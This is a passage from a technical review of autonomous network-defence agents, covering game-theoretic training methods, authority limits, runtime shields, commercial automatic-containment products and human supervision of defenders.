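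Security researchers have used the method since at least 2019. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) applies it to choosing which alerts analysts should investigate, and uses the same stopping rule. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) applies it to defences that keep changing a system's configuration so the attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

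If one side's loss is exactly the other's gain (a zero-sum game), the new policies also measure how much room for improvement remains. Let $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_A$ be the current mixtures, $\pi^*$ and $\alpha^*$ the best responses to them, and $v$ the best average score that any defender could guarantee. Then

$$V(\sigma_D,\alpha^*)\;\le\; v\;\le\; V(\pi^*,\sigma_A)$$

The left end is the current mixture's true worst case, so the gap between the two ends is an upper limit on the mixture's exploitability. When the gap reaches zero, the defender has the best possible guarantee.

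The loop will converge if each side has a finite number of possible policies and the best responses are exact. However, Bighashdel and colleagues note that it may have to add every policy in the game first, and they cite a proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in games with hidden information, which include network defence.

Computing exact best responses is also infeasible on any realistic network. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the version most researchers now use, train the new policies with reinforcement learning and estimate the table from simulations. A trained attacker usually makes the worst case look better than it is, and a trained defender that falls short of $\pi^*$ makes the upper end look too low. Both errors shrink the measured gap, so the loop may stop while serious weaknesses remain. If the attacker's training failed as badly as it did for Shaikh and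 colleagues' lone controller, the defender would appear unbeatable. Bighashdel and colleagues describe such a result as an equilibrium that nobody has refuted with the resources available.

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) compared PSRO with alternating training in an abstract game where two players compete for a resource such as a server. Each player can seize it, check who holds it at a smaller penalty, or wait, and neither sees the other's moves. Against the opponents used in training, the PSRO defender earned an average reward of 31 and the defender from alternating training earned 23. Against opponents left out of training, the averages were 32 and 14. This is good evidence that training against a population helps a defender generalise. The test does not measure the worst case, because the unseen opponents followed hand-written rules and had not adapted to the finished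 defender.

### Several ways of training each response

BAE Systems, a British defence company, has applied the double-oracle method to CAGE 2 and to PrimAITE, the UK programme's simulator. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to multiple response oracles, so that several training methods can supply new policies. Using several is a sensible precaution because no single kind of attacker search did best in both CAGE 4 and CyberWheel.

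Palmer and colleagues also tried to make each round cheaper by adding a bonus to the reward at every step:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

Here $\phi$ measures how promising a state is. Over an episode, almost all of these terms cancel, leaving only the values of $\phi$ at the first and last states. The bonus can therefore guide learning without changing which policy is best, provided that $\phi$ is zero at the end of the episode.

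Miles's *AI vs. AI* reports that BAE Systems reduced exploitability from 39.5 to −12.5 in CAGE 2, with attackers trained by PPO. In PrimAITE, with attackers produced by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, exploitability fell from 0.019 to 0.004.

These figures define exploitability differently from usual, as how much an attacker gains by switching from its current methods to the strongest new ones that training could find. A true best response can never do worse than the current methods, because the attacker could keep using them. The −12.5 therefore means the search failed to find even an equally good attacker, not that none exists.

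### CyGym and DOAR

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator for finding equilibria and uses it to model Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against American infrastructure. The network consists of Windows servers, three of which are domain controllers that manage logins for the rest. The attacker starts with control of 40% of the active machines and can probe for and exploit others. The defender can scan, clean or upgrade machines, block connections, or return the network to a saved copy. It gains reward for the work its machines complete and loses reward for compromised machines and for its own actions.

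Both sides can act on any group of machines at once, and 20 machines form more than a million groups. The DOAR algorithm therefore processes one machine at a time. A neural network estimates the long-term value of each possible action on that machine. DOAR keeps the few best actions and picks one at random, with higher-valued actions more likely, then combines its choices for all the machines into a joint action. It can miss an attack that benefits the attacker only if two machines are compromised together, so its responses improve on the current policies but may not be the best available.

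These are the average payoffs when three defences faced the attacker that DOAR had trained:

| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DOAR | −14.7 | 1,328 |
| None | −38.4 | 1,274 |
| Fixed schedule: scan every 7 days, full reset every 30 | −442.2 | 840 |

DOAR's defender scored best on its own measure, but it did so by tolerating the intruder. The attacker scored slightly higher against it than against no defence. The attacker scored far lower against the fixed schedule, but that schedule gave the defender a very poor score.

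That outcome follows from the values in the reward. When Lanier and Vorobeychik increased the reward for completed work, the defender scanned less, and when they penalized defensive actions heavily enough, it stopped defending entirely.

In a second experiment, the attacker also had a zero-day exploit unknown to the defender. DOAR's trained defender did better than no defence on both measures, scoring −32.4 instead of −108.4 and holding the attacker to 612 instead of 954.

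### Larger networks and fewer simulations

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, February 2026) introduces MetaDOAR, which adds a controller to DOAR that picks a few promising machines at each step and restricts DOAR to those. The number of machines it picks grows very slowly with the size of the network, from three out of 1,000 to four out of 10,000. MetaDOAR also reuses earlier value estimates for parts of the network that have not changed.

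Ignoring a machine may mean missing the best action. If the best remaining action is never worse than the best overall by more than $\Delta_{\max}$ in long-term value, the total loss against a fixed opponent is at most

$$\frac{\Delta_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 0.1 per decision could add up to 10. This assumes perfect value estimates, so learning errors and outdated stored values could make the real loss larger.

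On 1,000 machines, MetaDOAR's average payoff per machine was 0.140, compared with 0.070 for DOAR. On 10,000 machines, the averages were 0.010 and 0.006. Each result comes from only two training seeds, and the score averages the attacker's payoff with the defender's, so a more successful attacker could raise it. The paper describes the contest as a zero-sum game, but in such a game this average would always be zero. The experiment shows that the method can run on 10,000 machines, but gives little evidence that the resulting defender protects them better.

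Filling in the table of scores also takes a lot of computation. With 21 policies on each side there are 441 pairings, so even four episodes per pairing means simulating 1,764 episodes. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, September 2026) proposes simulating some pairings and predicting the scores of the rest from them. Its method, regret-weighted payoff sampling (RWPS), gives priority to pairings that the equilibrium is likely to use and whose predicted scores are uncertain. It also simulates a few pairings at random to catch prediction errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

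Many pairings turn out not to matter. To check an equilibrium within the table, it is enough to know how every defender does against the attackers that the equilibrium uses, and how every attacker does against the defenders that it uses. If there are $n_D$ defenders and $n_A$ attackers, and the equilibrium uses $s_D$ and $s_A$ of them, the number of pairings needed is

$$B^*=n_D s_A+n_A s_D-s_D s_A$$

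If each side has 21 policies and uses two of them, 80 of the 441 pairings include at least one policy in use. If each side uses 12, the number rises to 360, so skipping the other pairings saves little.

Lanier and colleagues tested RWPS for 12 rounds on an artificial game with a small equilibrium, simulating 5% of the pairings per round. The final exploitability was 2.4% of the payoff range, compared with 3.6% when they simulated every pairing, a difference that could be due to chance. RWPS used 256 episodes instead of 784. On a game whose equilibrium used 12 policies per side, RWPS did clearly worse than full simulation, with an exploitability of 8.2% compared with 4.5%.

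In CyGym, the researchers started with six policies per side and had already simulated 25 of the 36 pairings. RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one more. But this exploitability was measured against only the six attackers in the table, and no one trained a new attacker against the result. RWPS reduces the simulation needed to solve a table, but how well the table covers real attackers still depends on step 3 of the loop.

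### Adapting a defender to new attack actions

The loop can find new ways to combine an attacker's actions, but only actions that the simulator includes. In October 2026, Potteiger and colleagues studied what to do when attackers gain new actions. They added service flooding and a stealthy exploit to CAGE 2, then trained attackers against existing defenders for 12,500 episodes per run and kept the best of four runs.

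Even without the new actions, trained attackers exposed a difference between two defenders that scripted attackers had not. Cardiff University's competition winner and a CAGE 2 version of KEEP both stopped the scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, from ever disrupting the operational server. A trained attacker disrupted it on 66% of steps against Cardiff's defender but never against KEEP.

KEEP also failed with the new actions. Potteiger and colleagues then retrained it against a mixture of the trained attacker, B-line and Meander. Before retraining, it scored −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander.

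| Actions added | Trained attacker, before | Trained attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

When the attacker could use both actions, it disrupted the server on 63% of steps before retraining and on none afterwards. When it could use only the stealthy exploit, disruption fell from 71% of steps to 8%.

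The defender became somewhat worse against the original attackers, although it had kept training against them. Its losses rose by 19–67% against B-line and by 12–29% against Meander. The increases were at most 10 points, and neither attacker disrupted the server, so the trade-off was clearly worthwhile if the new attacks are a real threat.

It is less clear how long the improvement would last. Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defender against the attacker it had trained on. They did not test it against a new attacker trained to beat it, which is the test that the protected Go programs failed. When flooding was available, the attackers' hand-designed reward also encouraged them to flood at least three machines before advancing through the network. An attacker with a different strategy might find a weakness that these attackers missed.

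### Costs and limits

Computing time limits how many rounds anyone can run. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which presents a method for training network defenders, used three days on one graphics processor for each training configuration. MetaDOAR used 10 to 15 rounds. If every best response took three days and each round added one new policy per side, that many rounds would need 60 to 90 processor-days. This estimate excludes the simulations for the table and any repeat runs to check that the result wasn't due to chance. A major change to the network could make much of this work obsolete.

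The guarantee covers only attacks that the simulator can represent. CyGym's model of zero-day exploits relaxes this limit a little. The defender is not told which exploit the attacker has, only the range of possible exploits and how likely each one is, so it can prepare for an unknown flaw of a familiar kind. Forged sensor readings or instructions planted in a log would remain outside the game unless the designers added them to the attacker's actions.

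Forgetting can also return at deployment if an organisation installs only the newest policy or the one with the best average score, because the guarantee applies to the mixture of policies. In the MiniCAGE example, using the Meander specialist alone lowers the worst-case score from −66.7 to −79.0. To keep the guarantee, the organisation has to store and maintain several policies and choose among them unpredictably, which also makes the defender's behaviour harder for its own staff to anticipate.

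The zero-sum assumption is harder to satisfy. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium mixture guarantees its score against every attacker in the game, whatever that attacker wants. When the two sides value outcomes differently, as in CyGym, an equilibrium guarantees only that the attacker cannot increase its own payoff by switching strategies.

Suppose a thief gains 10 by copying data, which costs the company 20, and gains 2 by wiping the servers, which costs the company 500. An equilibrium defender may leave the servers open to wiping because the thief gains more by copying data, and a saboteur would then cause the full loss of 500. Designers can prepare the defender for a saboteur by training it against an attacker rewarded only for the company's losses. The defender may then accept more disruption to prevent sabotage, even on a network where theft is more likely.

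## Limits on what a defender may do without asking

Training cannot prepare a defender for every attack, so an organisation also has to limit the damage when the defender is wrong. An authority limit defines which actions the defender may take without asking, on which machines, how often and for how long. People set these limits in advance because nobody would have time to discuss them during an attack.

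Something other than the policy has to enforce the limit. A reward penalty discourages a forbidden action, but the policy may still take it when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. Separate software can block the command, or the defender's account can lack permission to run it.

### Permitted actions and protected machines

The simplest limits are a list of actions the defender may take without asking and a list of machines and accounts it may not touch. If the enforcement works, both limits hold however bad the defender's judgement is, so a defender without permission to rebuild machines cannot wipe one by mistake.

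Lists of protected systems depend on an accurate inventory. If a hospital replaces a server and nobody updates the list, the list doesn't cover the new server. A list of names also doesn't record dependencies, so a defender could leave a protected database alone but isolate the only server that connects to it.

Machines that are exempt from automated responses are also good places for an attacker to hide. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how administrators can exempt users, groups of devices and network addresses, but advises against it because each exemption weakens protection. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* recommends that business managers help choose the exemptions, and that the company plan what to do when an exempt machine shows signs of attack. A company can also require approval for particular actions. Trend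 Micro, for example, lets its customers choose who must approve isolating a machine.

Research on learned defenders has paid little attention to such lists. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question which actions security teams' policies would permit. They favour several specialised agents with few actions each, which would be easier to test than one agent with many. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024) restricted a learned defender's actions in a simulated industrial network, mainly to speed up training, and left safety-based restrictions to future work.

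### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold lets the defender act only when the probability of an attack exceeds a set value, such as the $C/(C+L)$ derived earlier. If alerts scored at 90% or more are real at least nine times out of ten, no more than a tenth of the resulting actions will be mistakes on average. To rely on this limit, the organisation has to check the scores against confirmed outcomes on its own network, because software that is normal at one company can look like an attack at another.

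An attacker who can produce convincing evidence of an intrusion can make a defender act, whatever its threshold. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), Enriquez examined this weakness in automatic attack disruption, a Microsoft feature that contains intrusions without asking. Enriquez imitated an intruder on several accounts in a test network with 18 users. The feature disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and made the domain inaccessible, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

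The test used one small network, and a company that had exempted an administrator account might have fared better. Still, a per-account threshold does not reflect that disabling the last administrator does far more harm than disabling the first.

### Caps on the number of actions

If the defender may isolate at most $k$ machines in any hour and each isolation ends after $d$ hours, at most $kd$ machines can be isolated at once. With ten isolations per hour lasting four hours each, the maximum is 40. The hourly limit must apply to every 60-minute period, because a counter that resets on the hour would allow 20 isolations within two minutes. All defenders must also share one counter, or five defenders with a cap of ten each could isolate 50 machines in an hour.

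In Enriquez's test, a cap of three would have left 15 accounts working, though the three could still have included the administrator's.

An attacker can exhaust a cap of ten isolations by provoking the defender into isolating ten unimportant laptops, and then attack an eleventh machine. Reserving part of the cap for important machines makes this harder, and alerting a person when half of it has been used gives them time to intervene. Neither measure helps much against a fast worm. A worm whose infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, as Slammer's did, would reach its eleventh machine in about 29 seconds. The defender then needs a different response, such as blocking the worm's traffic across the network, and that response needs its own limits.

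### Expiry and rollback

An expiring response ends after a fixed time unless someone renews it, so a mistake that nobody notices still ends. The timer must keep running if the defender fails and be able to reach the affected machine.

An attacker can wait out a temporary isolation because malware on the laptop is still there when the isolation ends. The defender could renew the isolation whenever the laptop tries to contact a suspicious address, but malware that stays dormant until the time is up would not trigger a renewal. When a strict response expires, it is safer to switch to a milder one, such as allowing access to email only, until someone has checked the machine.

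Automatic rollback undoes a response when a check shows that it has caused harm. For example, if an ordering system stops answering after a firewall change, software can restore the previous rules. Rollback needs a record of the earlier settings and a working connection. According to trackr.live, a computer that sends all its traffic through a virtual private network can lose contact with Microsoft's security service when the service isolates it. An attacker could abuse rollback by overloading the ordering system just after the defender blocks an attack, so that the check fails and the software removes the block.

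Rollback restores settings, but it cannot recover lost working time or undo a missed payment deadline. Rebuilding a machine can destroy evidence of how the attacker got in. Disabling every administrator may leave nobody able to reverse the defender's actions, so the organisation needs a well-guarded emergency account that the defender cannot disable.

Other software can also reverse a response too soon. Microsoft warns that a routine script to keep all employees' accounts enabled could re-enable an account that attack disruption has just disabled.

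### Runtime shields

A runtime shield is a separate program that checks each proposed action against a safety rule and blocks any that could lead to a violation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) distinguishes a pre-shield, which filters the options before the policy chooses, from a post-shield, which corrects the choice afterwards. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield needs the safety rule, a simplified model of the environment and the system's observed behaviour. It does not need access to the policy's inner workings, so it can check a neural network that nobody fully understands.

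For a network defender that takes turns with an attacker, the algorithm is:

```
Before use:
  Bad = every state that breaks the safety rule
  Repeat until Bad stops growing:
    add each attacker-turn state with at least one move into Bad
    add each defender-turn state where every action leads into Bad

At each defender turn:
  Allowed = actions whose next state is not in Bad
  if the policy's action is in Allowed, carry it out
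  otherwise carry out a preset action from Allowed
```

If the network starts outside Bad, the defender always has at least one allowed action and the rule is never broken. According to *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this guarantee holds only when there is no uncertainty and while the shield is in use.

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, computed such a shield for a simulated network of five machines. The attacker must never hold or destroy the database and the backup server at the same time, and at least three machines must stay running, not counting isolated ones. The attacker could spread to linked machines and could try to destroy machines at most twice.

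The shield has to account for what the attacker could do next. Suppose the defender has isolated one machine and wants to isolate a second. That would leave three running, which the rule permits. But if the attacker controls one of those three and could destroy it next, only two might be left, so the shield blocks the second isolation.

Hsain and Almuhammadi then trained an attacker and a defender against each other within these limits. They did ten training runs on each of five versions of the problem, all of which had a safe strategy.

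| Version | Average share of defender's actions permitted | Average share of machines clean |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 72% | 53.9% |
| Many more links between machines | 71% | 22.7% |
| No limit on destructive actions | 46% | 47.5% |
| Only two machines must stay running | 82% | 77.9% |
| One forgotten remote-access link removed | 73% | 80.7% |

A shield can keep its guarantee even when the network is in poor condition. When the network had many more links, fewer than a quarter of the machines were clean on average, but the rule was never broken. Removing one link from the original network helped far more than the small change in permitted actions would suggest. Both sides trained within the limits throughout, so the experiment does not measure how much adding a shield would help or hurt an unshielded defender.

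This shield has access to the true state of every machine, including compromises that the defender has not discovered, which is the largest obstacle to real use. A real shield would have to rely on the same imperfect sensors as the defender, and forged readings could cause errors in both. The number of states also grows very quickly with the number of machines. Five machines give 150,000 states, and 13, the number in CAGE 2, would give about 59 billion under the same rules.

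Some methods relax these requirements. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) describes shields that estimate how safe each action is and block those below a threshold, which gives a high probability of safety instead of a guarantee. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that analyses actions during use instead of covering every state in advance, but this requires extra computation. The extra computation matters because an inefficient shield can slow down or crash the system it protects, according to *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024).

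Teams of defenders also need a shared check, because two defenders might each isolate a machine in a way that is safe alone but breaks the rule when both do it. The survey describes both a single shield for the whole team and several shields that each cover part of the team.

Shields are still rare in research on network defence. Hsain and Almuhammadi say that work on the CAGE challenges relies on softer methods, such as penalties in the reward. An earlier exception is *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021). It adds a constraint solver, a program that tests whether a set of requirements can all hold at once, to a learned defender's decision loop. The solver checks decisions against safety and security requirements, and its results also guide the learning.

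### Two systems in live use

Microsoft and Darktrace both sell products that respond to intrusions automatically. Microsoft says its product combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies the assets the attacker controls and then contains them. Darktrace's product responds to unusual network activity. The table lists the limits that the companies document.

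| Limit | Microsoft's automatic attack disruption | Darktrace's autonomous response |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Disable or contain a user; contain or isolate a device | Block certain connections or all traffic; allow only a device's normal behaviour |
| Scope | Administrators can exempt users, device groups and network addresses | Administrators can restrict it to certain devices, times and events |
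| Evidence | Detectors with a precision of at least 99% | Activity that departs from normal behaviour |
| Human approval | Not needed unless administrators exempt the asset | Optional "Human Confirmation" mode |
| Reversal | Staff can undo any action | Staff with the right permission can clear an action |

The reversal entry for Darktrace comes from Cisco, whose software can clear a Darktrace action that is already in force.

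Microsoft's device isolation, which was in preview in May 2026, applies only to workstations and ends after a set time unless staff end it sooner. On domain controllers, which manage logins for a Windows network, Microsoft's security product, Defender, blocks only the network functions that the attacker is using and leaves essential ones running (AvivSharon, 2025, *Automatic attack disruption*).

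Microsoft's attack disruption can act without approval on device groups set to the "Semi" level, even though that level requires approval for some clean-up actions. Only the "No automated response" level exempts a group.

The 99% figure means that at least 99% of the relevant detections are real, according to Microsoft's own production data. It does not measure how many attacks the system misses, and precision may differ between companies. According to trackr.live, Microsoft has not published false-positive rates for the wider deployment.

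Microsoft promotes device isolation with a case at QNET, a direct-selling company. Its system isolated a workstation there 128 seconds after the first detection, taking 102 seconds to decide and 26 to carry out the isolation. Microsoft says this stopped the attack before the second-stage malware could establish itself, though by its own timeline that malware had already run and begun preparing to survive a restart. The timeline does support the claim that no further malicious activity followed. However, this is one case that Microsoft chose, and nobody can know how far the attack would have gone without the isolation.

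Darktrace promises "surgical precision" and says that 85% of its customers use detection and autonomous response together, but we cannot tell from this how many let the product act without confirmation. Darktrace also describes an infected device at a customer that used Human Confirmation mode. Nobody approved the proposed response, probably because it was early morning and staff were not yet online. The device made hundreds of thousands of attempts to contact the attacker's servers before staff removed it. Darktrace says that autonomous mode would have prevented the attack entirely by blocking outgoing connections for an hour. That is possible, but any malware already on the device could have tried again after the hour.

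Neither company describes a response policy learned by trial and error. Microsoft uses several kinds of machine learning, including neural networks and small language models, mainly to detect attacks and connect evidence. At QNET, its system chose to isolate a machine because malicious code was running on it with no sign of spreading, then started a fixed playbook called IsolateDevice. Microsoft does not explain how the system compares possible responses.

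Learning affects Darktrace's responses more directly, because a learned model of a device's normal behaviour can determine which connections stay open. But that model learns to recognise normal behaviour, whereas the policies tested in CAGE learn which sequence of actions earns the most reward. These products are therefore weak evidence about those policies, though they are good evidence that automatic containment is practical.

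### Limits for three responses

Suppose a company sets limits for isolating a laptop, disabling an administrator account and disconnecting a domain controller. All the losses here are invented.

| Response | Loss if mistaken, $C$ | Extra loss from waiting, $L$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | \$1,000 | \$19,000 | 5% |
| Disable an administrator account | \$60,000 | \$240,000 | 20% |
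| Disconnect a domain controller | \$2,000,000 | \$500,000 | 80% |

Disconnecting the domain controller could stop the whole company from working, so the company looks for a milder response. Blocking only the attacker's traffic would cost \$50,000 if mistaken and prevent 90% of the loss from waiting. Its threshold is 50,000/500,000, or 10%. Once that block is in place, waiting for approval to disconnect the machine risks only the remaining \$50,000, and the threshold for disconnecting it unasked rises to

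$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000+50{,}000}=97.6\%$$

An attacker who can fake evidence might reach even that, so the company always requires approval for a full disconnection.

| Response | Duration | Other limits | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 4 hours, then email only until an analyst checks it | 10 per hour | Message the on-call analyst; phone after the fifth in an hour |
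| Disable an administrator account | 30 minutes, then no administrator rights until a person confirms the account is safe | One at a time; never the emergency account | Phone the on-call analyst, then the security manager after 10 minutes |
| Block the attacker's traffic to a domain controller | Until a person reviews it | One controller at a time | Phone the on-call analyst and the IT manager |
| Disconnect a domain controller | Until a person ends it | Only with approval | Same two people; the milder block stays until one answers |

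The escalation route has to specify what happens if nobody answers, or a missing reply will have the same effect as a refusal, as it did for Darktrace's customer. The analyst should also look for other compromised accounts, because Microsoft reports that attackers create dormant accounts with high privileges to keep their access. A separate checker can block any combination of actions that would leave the company without a working administrator or a reachable domain controller.

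### The price of tighter limits

Tighter limits reduce the harm from mistaken actions but increase the harm from inaction. Suppose the company receives 1,200 laptop alerts in a year: 1,000 with a 2% chance of being real, 100 with a 50% chance and 100 with a 99% chance. Suppose also that no cap applies and that acting immediately prevents the full \$19,000 loss from waiting.

| Threshold | Laptops isolated by mistake | Real attacks left waiting | Total loss |
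|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,031 | 0 | \$1,031,000 |
| 5% | 51 | 20 | \$431,000 |
| 95% | 1 | 70 | \$1,331,000 |

The strictest threshold results in only one mistake but the highest total loss. A system that acts only on near-certain evidence, as Microsoft's is meant to, can therefore be too cautious when the response is cheap and reversible. The same caution is sensible for a domain controller, where one mistake costs \$2,000,000.

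If analysts work only during the day, the company could require stronger evidence then and let the defender act on weaker evidence at night, when waiting for an analyst does more harm. An attacker who learns the schedule may provoke false alarms at night, so the cap on what the defender may do without asking should not rise at night.

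## Human supervision while the defender acts and afterwards

When a defender acts without approval, people can still stop it, correct it, review what it did and change its limits or priorities. An order to stop helps only if it arrives before most of the damage is done, but a review can often wait until the next morning. The evidence on how well supervision works comes from simulators and small experiments, not from live networks.

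### Orders that never run

Rice and colleagues measured how much a supervisor's corrections could improve the two CAGE 4 reference defenders. The supervisor was a script that could see which machines the attacker really controlled. When it found a compromised machine, it ordered the defender responsible to restore it, then gave that defender no more orders for at least 32 steps.

Because CAGE 4 silently drops any order to a defender that is still finishing an earlier action, Rice and colleagues compared a script that sent each order at once, even if the defender was busy, with one that made its decision only when the defender was free. They ran every version from the same 100 starting conditions. The scores below are against the harsher attacker that they wrote by hand.

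| Measure | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time defenders were busy, with orders sent at once | 38.5% | 52.9% |
| Orders that ran when sent at once | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Orders that ran when held until the defender was free | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Score without a supervisor | −1,116 | −843 |
| Score with orders sent at once | −663 | −744 |
| Score with orders held | −491 | −428 |

Holding orders raised KEEP's score by 172.7 points (95% interval 133.8 to 212.2) and H-MARL Expert's by 316.3 points (241.5 to 393.9). Restore penalties account for only 12 and 21 of those points, respectively. The 1% of held orders that did not run probably came too late in the episode to finish.

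H-MARL Expert missed more orders partly because it was busier. Timing also contributed, as 35.8% of orders got through, compared with 47.1% if they had been sent at random moments. This is probably because a defender is busiest when the attacker is active, which is also when a supervisor has most to correct.

Some of the damage came from the script's waiting rule, under which it sent nothing for 32 steps after a dropped order. A person might also wait if they believed the order had gone through, but a supervisor who noticed the failure and tried again would reduce the damage.

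Even a supervisor with perfect information had little to correct against the standard attacker. Held orders improved KEEP's score by 12.5 points and H-MARL Expert's by 3.3, though the second gain could be due to chance. Sending the same orders immediately lowered the scores by 12.8 and 24.3 points, respectively, because the penalties outweighed the benefit of the Restores that ran.

Giving more orders did not help either. Without the 32-step gap, the script sent KEEP about 402 orders per episode, and about 74 of them ran. The score fell by 333 points, and the extra Restore penalties more than account for the fall. With orders held, the same script did about as well as no supervisor.

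Before they noticed the dropped orders, Rice and colleagues had drawn two mistaken conclusions that would have been plausible advice for training human supervisors. The first was that H-MARL Expert was much harder to correct than KEEP. The script had recovered only 14% of the extra loss that the harsher attacker caused H-MARL Expert, compared with 49% for KEEP. With orders held, the shares were 59% and 67%, with overlapping intervals. The second was that a supervisor should spread orders out, because KEEP had scored −874 with a rapid burst and −680 with spaced orders. With orders held, KEEP scored −328 with the burst, 163 points better than with spaced orders.

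### What a supervisor's screen should show

A supervisor needs to know whether a defender is busy, whether it has accepted an order, and whether the action has finished. A screen that confirms only that an order was issued would have misled H-MARL Expert's supervisor about nearly two-thirds of orders. Rice and colleagues recommend that the simulator reject such orders with an error and report when a defender is busy.

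Software could also accept the order and queue it. Rice and colleagues tested this by keeping the first order the script issued during a busy spell and delivering it when the defender became free. Compared with holding the decision itself, queuing made no detectable difference to KEEP but lowered H-MARL Expert's score by 29.9 points (interval 7.2 to 53.4). They did not establish why, but the order may have been out of date by the time it ran, so a queue should at least recheck the target before acting.

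A supervisor on a real network may need to cancel the rebuild of a healthy server while it is under way, so an emergency stop should not wait in a queue. CAGE 4 has no way to interrupt an action. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose in *SecODD* that an operator should be able to halt a defender through at least two independent channels, and that halting it should also reduce its permissions. They would suspend a defender's authority to take an action whenever a rehearsal of the rollback failed or took too long. They applied these design requirements to two written scenarios, not to a running system.

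The experiment by Rice and colleagues used a script as the supervisor, so it does not show how well people would do the job. The script had access to compromises that no sensor had reported, responded instantly and could monitor all five defenders without tiring. People might still add more than the script did, because it could order only Restores. A person might block traffic instead, or know that the suspicious activity is planned maintenance.

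### How people perform as supervisors

Research on this problem began with industrial plants, aircraft and other automated machinery. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest cases but without the practice they need to handle them. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how people take over from automation, using a navigation task with an automated adviser. When the adviser failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide. People who had kept more control over the task stayed better informed.

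People can also rely on a system too much or too little, and trust is only part of the reason. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with software agents, describes a study in which assertive wording made people rely more on an AI system without trusting it more. Confident reports from a defender, such as "threat contained", might similarly discourage people from checking its work, regardless of how accurate the defender is.

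Few experiments have had people work alongside an automated network defender. In one, at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2022, Blakely, Billings and colleagues gave a prototype to three of six teams, chosen at random (*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*). The teams pursued competing objectives while monitoring a simulated power grid. With only three teams in each group, only a very large effect would stand out from ordinary differences between teams.

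In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) tested 80 people from software and IT services, who defended a simulated cloud system with six points of attack. In each of 40 rounds, a player chose one point to protect and a learning attacker chose one to target. Half the players saw estimates of where the attacker was likely to strike. The estimates did not reliably improve protection, though the study was too small to detect a modest benefit. Players were more likely to protect the same point again after a success than after a failure. An attacker could exploit this habit, which the automated defenders did not show.

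These players worked alone, so the study does not measure how well people supervise a defender. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a design that would come closer to measuring this. Each participant oversaw four software agents in a target-identification task under four conditions: with no help from the agents, with their advice, with a requirement to approve each identification, and with only the power to veto identifications. Nobody has published a comparable test with learned network defenders.

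Supervisors' mistakes can cancel the benefit of a veto. Let $p$ be the share of the defender's responses that are correct. The supervisor reverses a share $a$ of the mistaken ones, saving $S$ each time, and a share $b$ of the correct ones, losing $L$ each time. The average benefit per response is

$$(1-p)\,a\,S-p\,b\,L$$

Suppose that 90% of responses are correct, and that the supervisor reverses 80% of the mistaken ones and 2% of the correct ones. Suppose also that each reversal of a mistake comes in time to save half its cost. With the invented losses used earlier for the three responses, the averages are:

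| Response | Saved by reversing mistakes | Lost by reversing correct responses | Net benefit of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | \$40 | \$342 | −\$302 |
| Disable an administrator account | \$2,400 | \$4,320 | −\$1,920 |
| Disconnect a domain controller, with the attacker's traffic already blocked | \$80,000 | \$900 | \$79,100 |

For the laptop, the veto is worthwhile only if the supervisor reverses fewer than about one in 430 correct isolations. Supervisors are therefore more useful reviewing disruptive responses than frequent minor ones. For laptops, it may be enough to let the isolation expire and have an analyst look for patterns, such as the same program setting off every false alarm.

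A veto also depends on someone being there to use it. Kang and colleagues propose measuring the probability that a qualified person could override the defender within a set time. They would estimate it from records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts and from tests of the override controls. The probability would have been close to zero for the Darktrace customer whose staff did not answer the confirmation request.

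### Logs and explanations for review

A reviewer has to reconstruct what the defender knew, what it did and whether anyone could have intervened. Kang and colleagues would record the following for each decision:

- the alerts and other information the defender received
- the versions of the model, policy and playbook in use
- the actions it considered and its confidence scores
- the commands that ran, and any attempt to override them

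They would store these records where the defender cannot rewrite them and, for high-impact systems, send them over a one-way link. A log also has to distinguish the actions ordered from the actions that ran. CAGE 4's log records a dropped order as a step in which the defender did nothing, so a reviewer could not tell it from a decision to wait.

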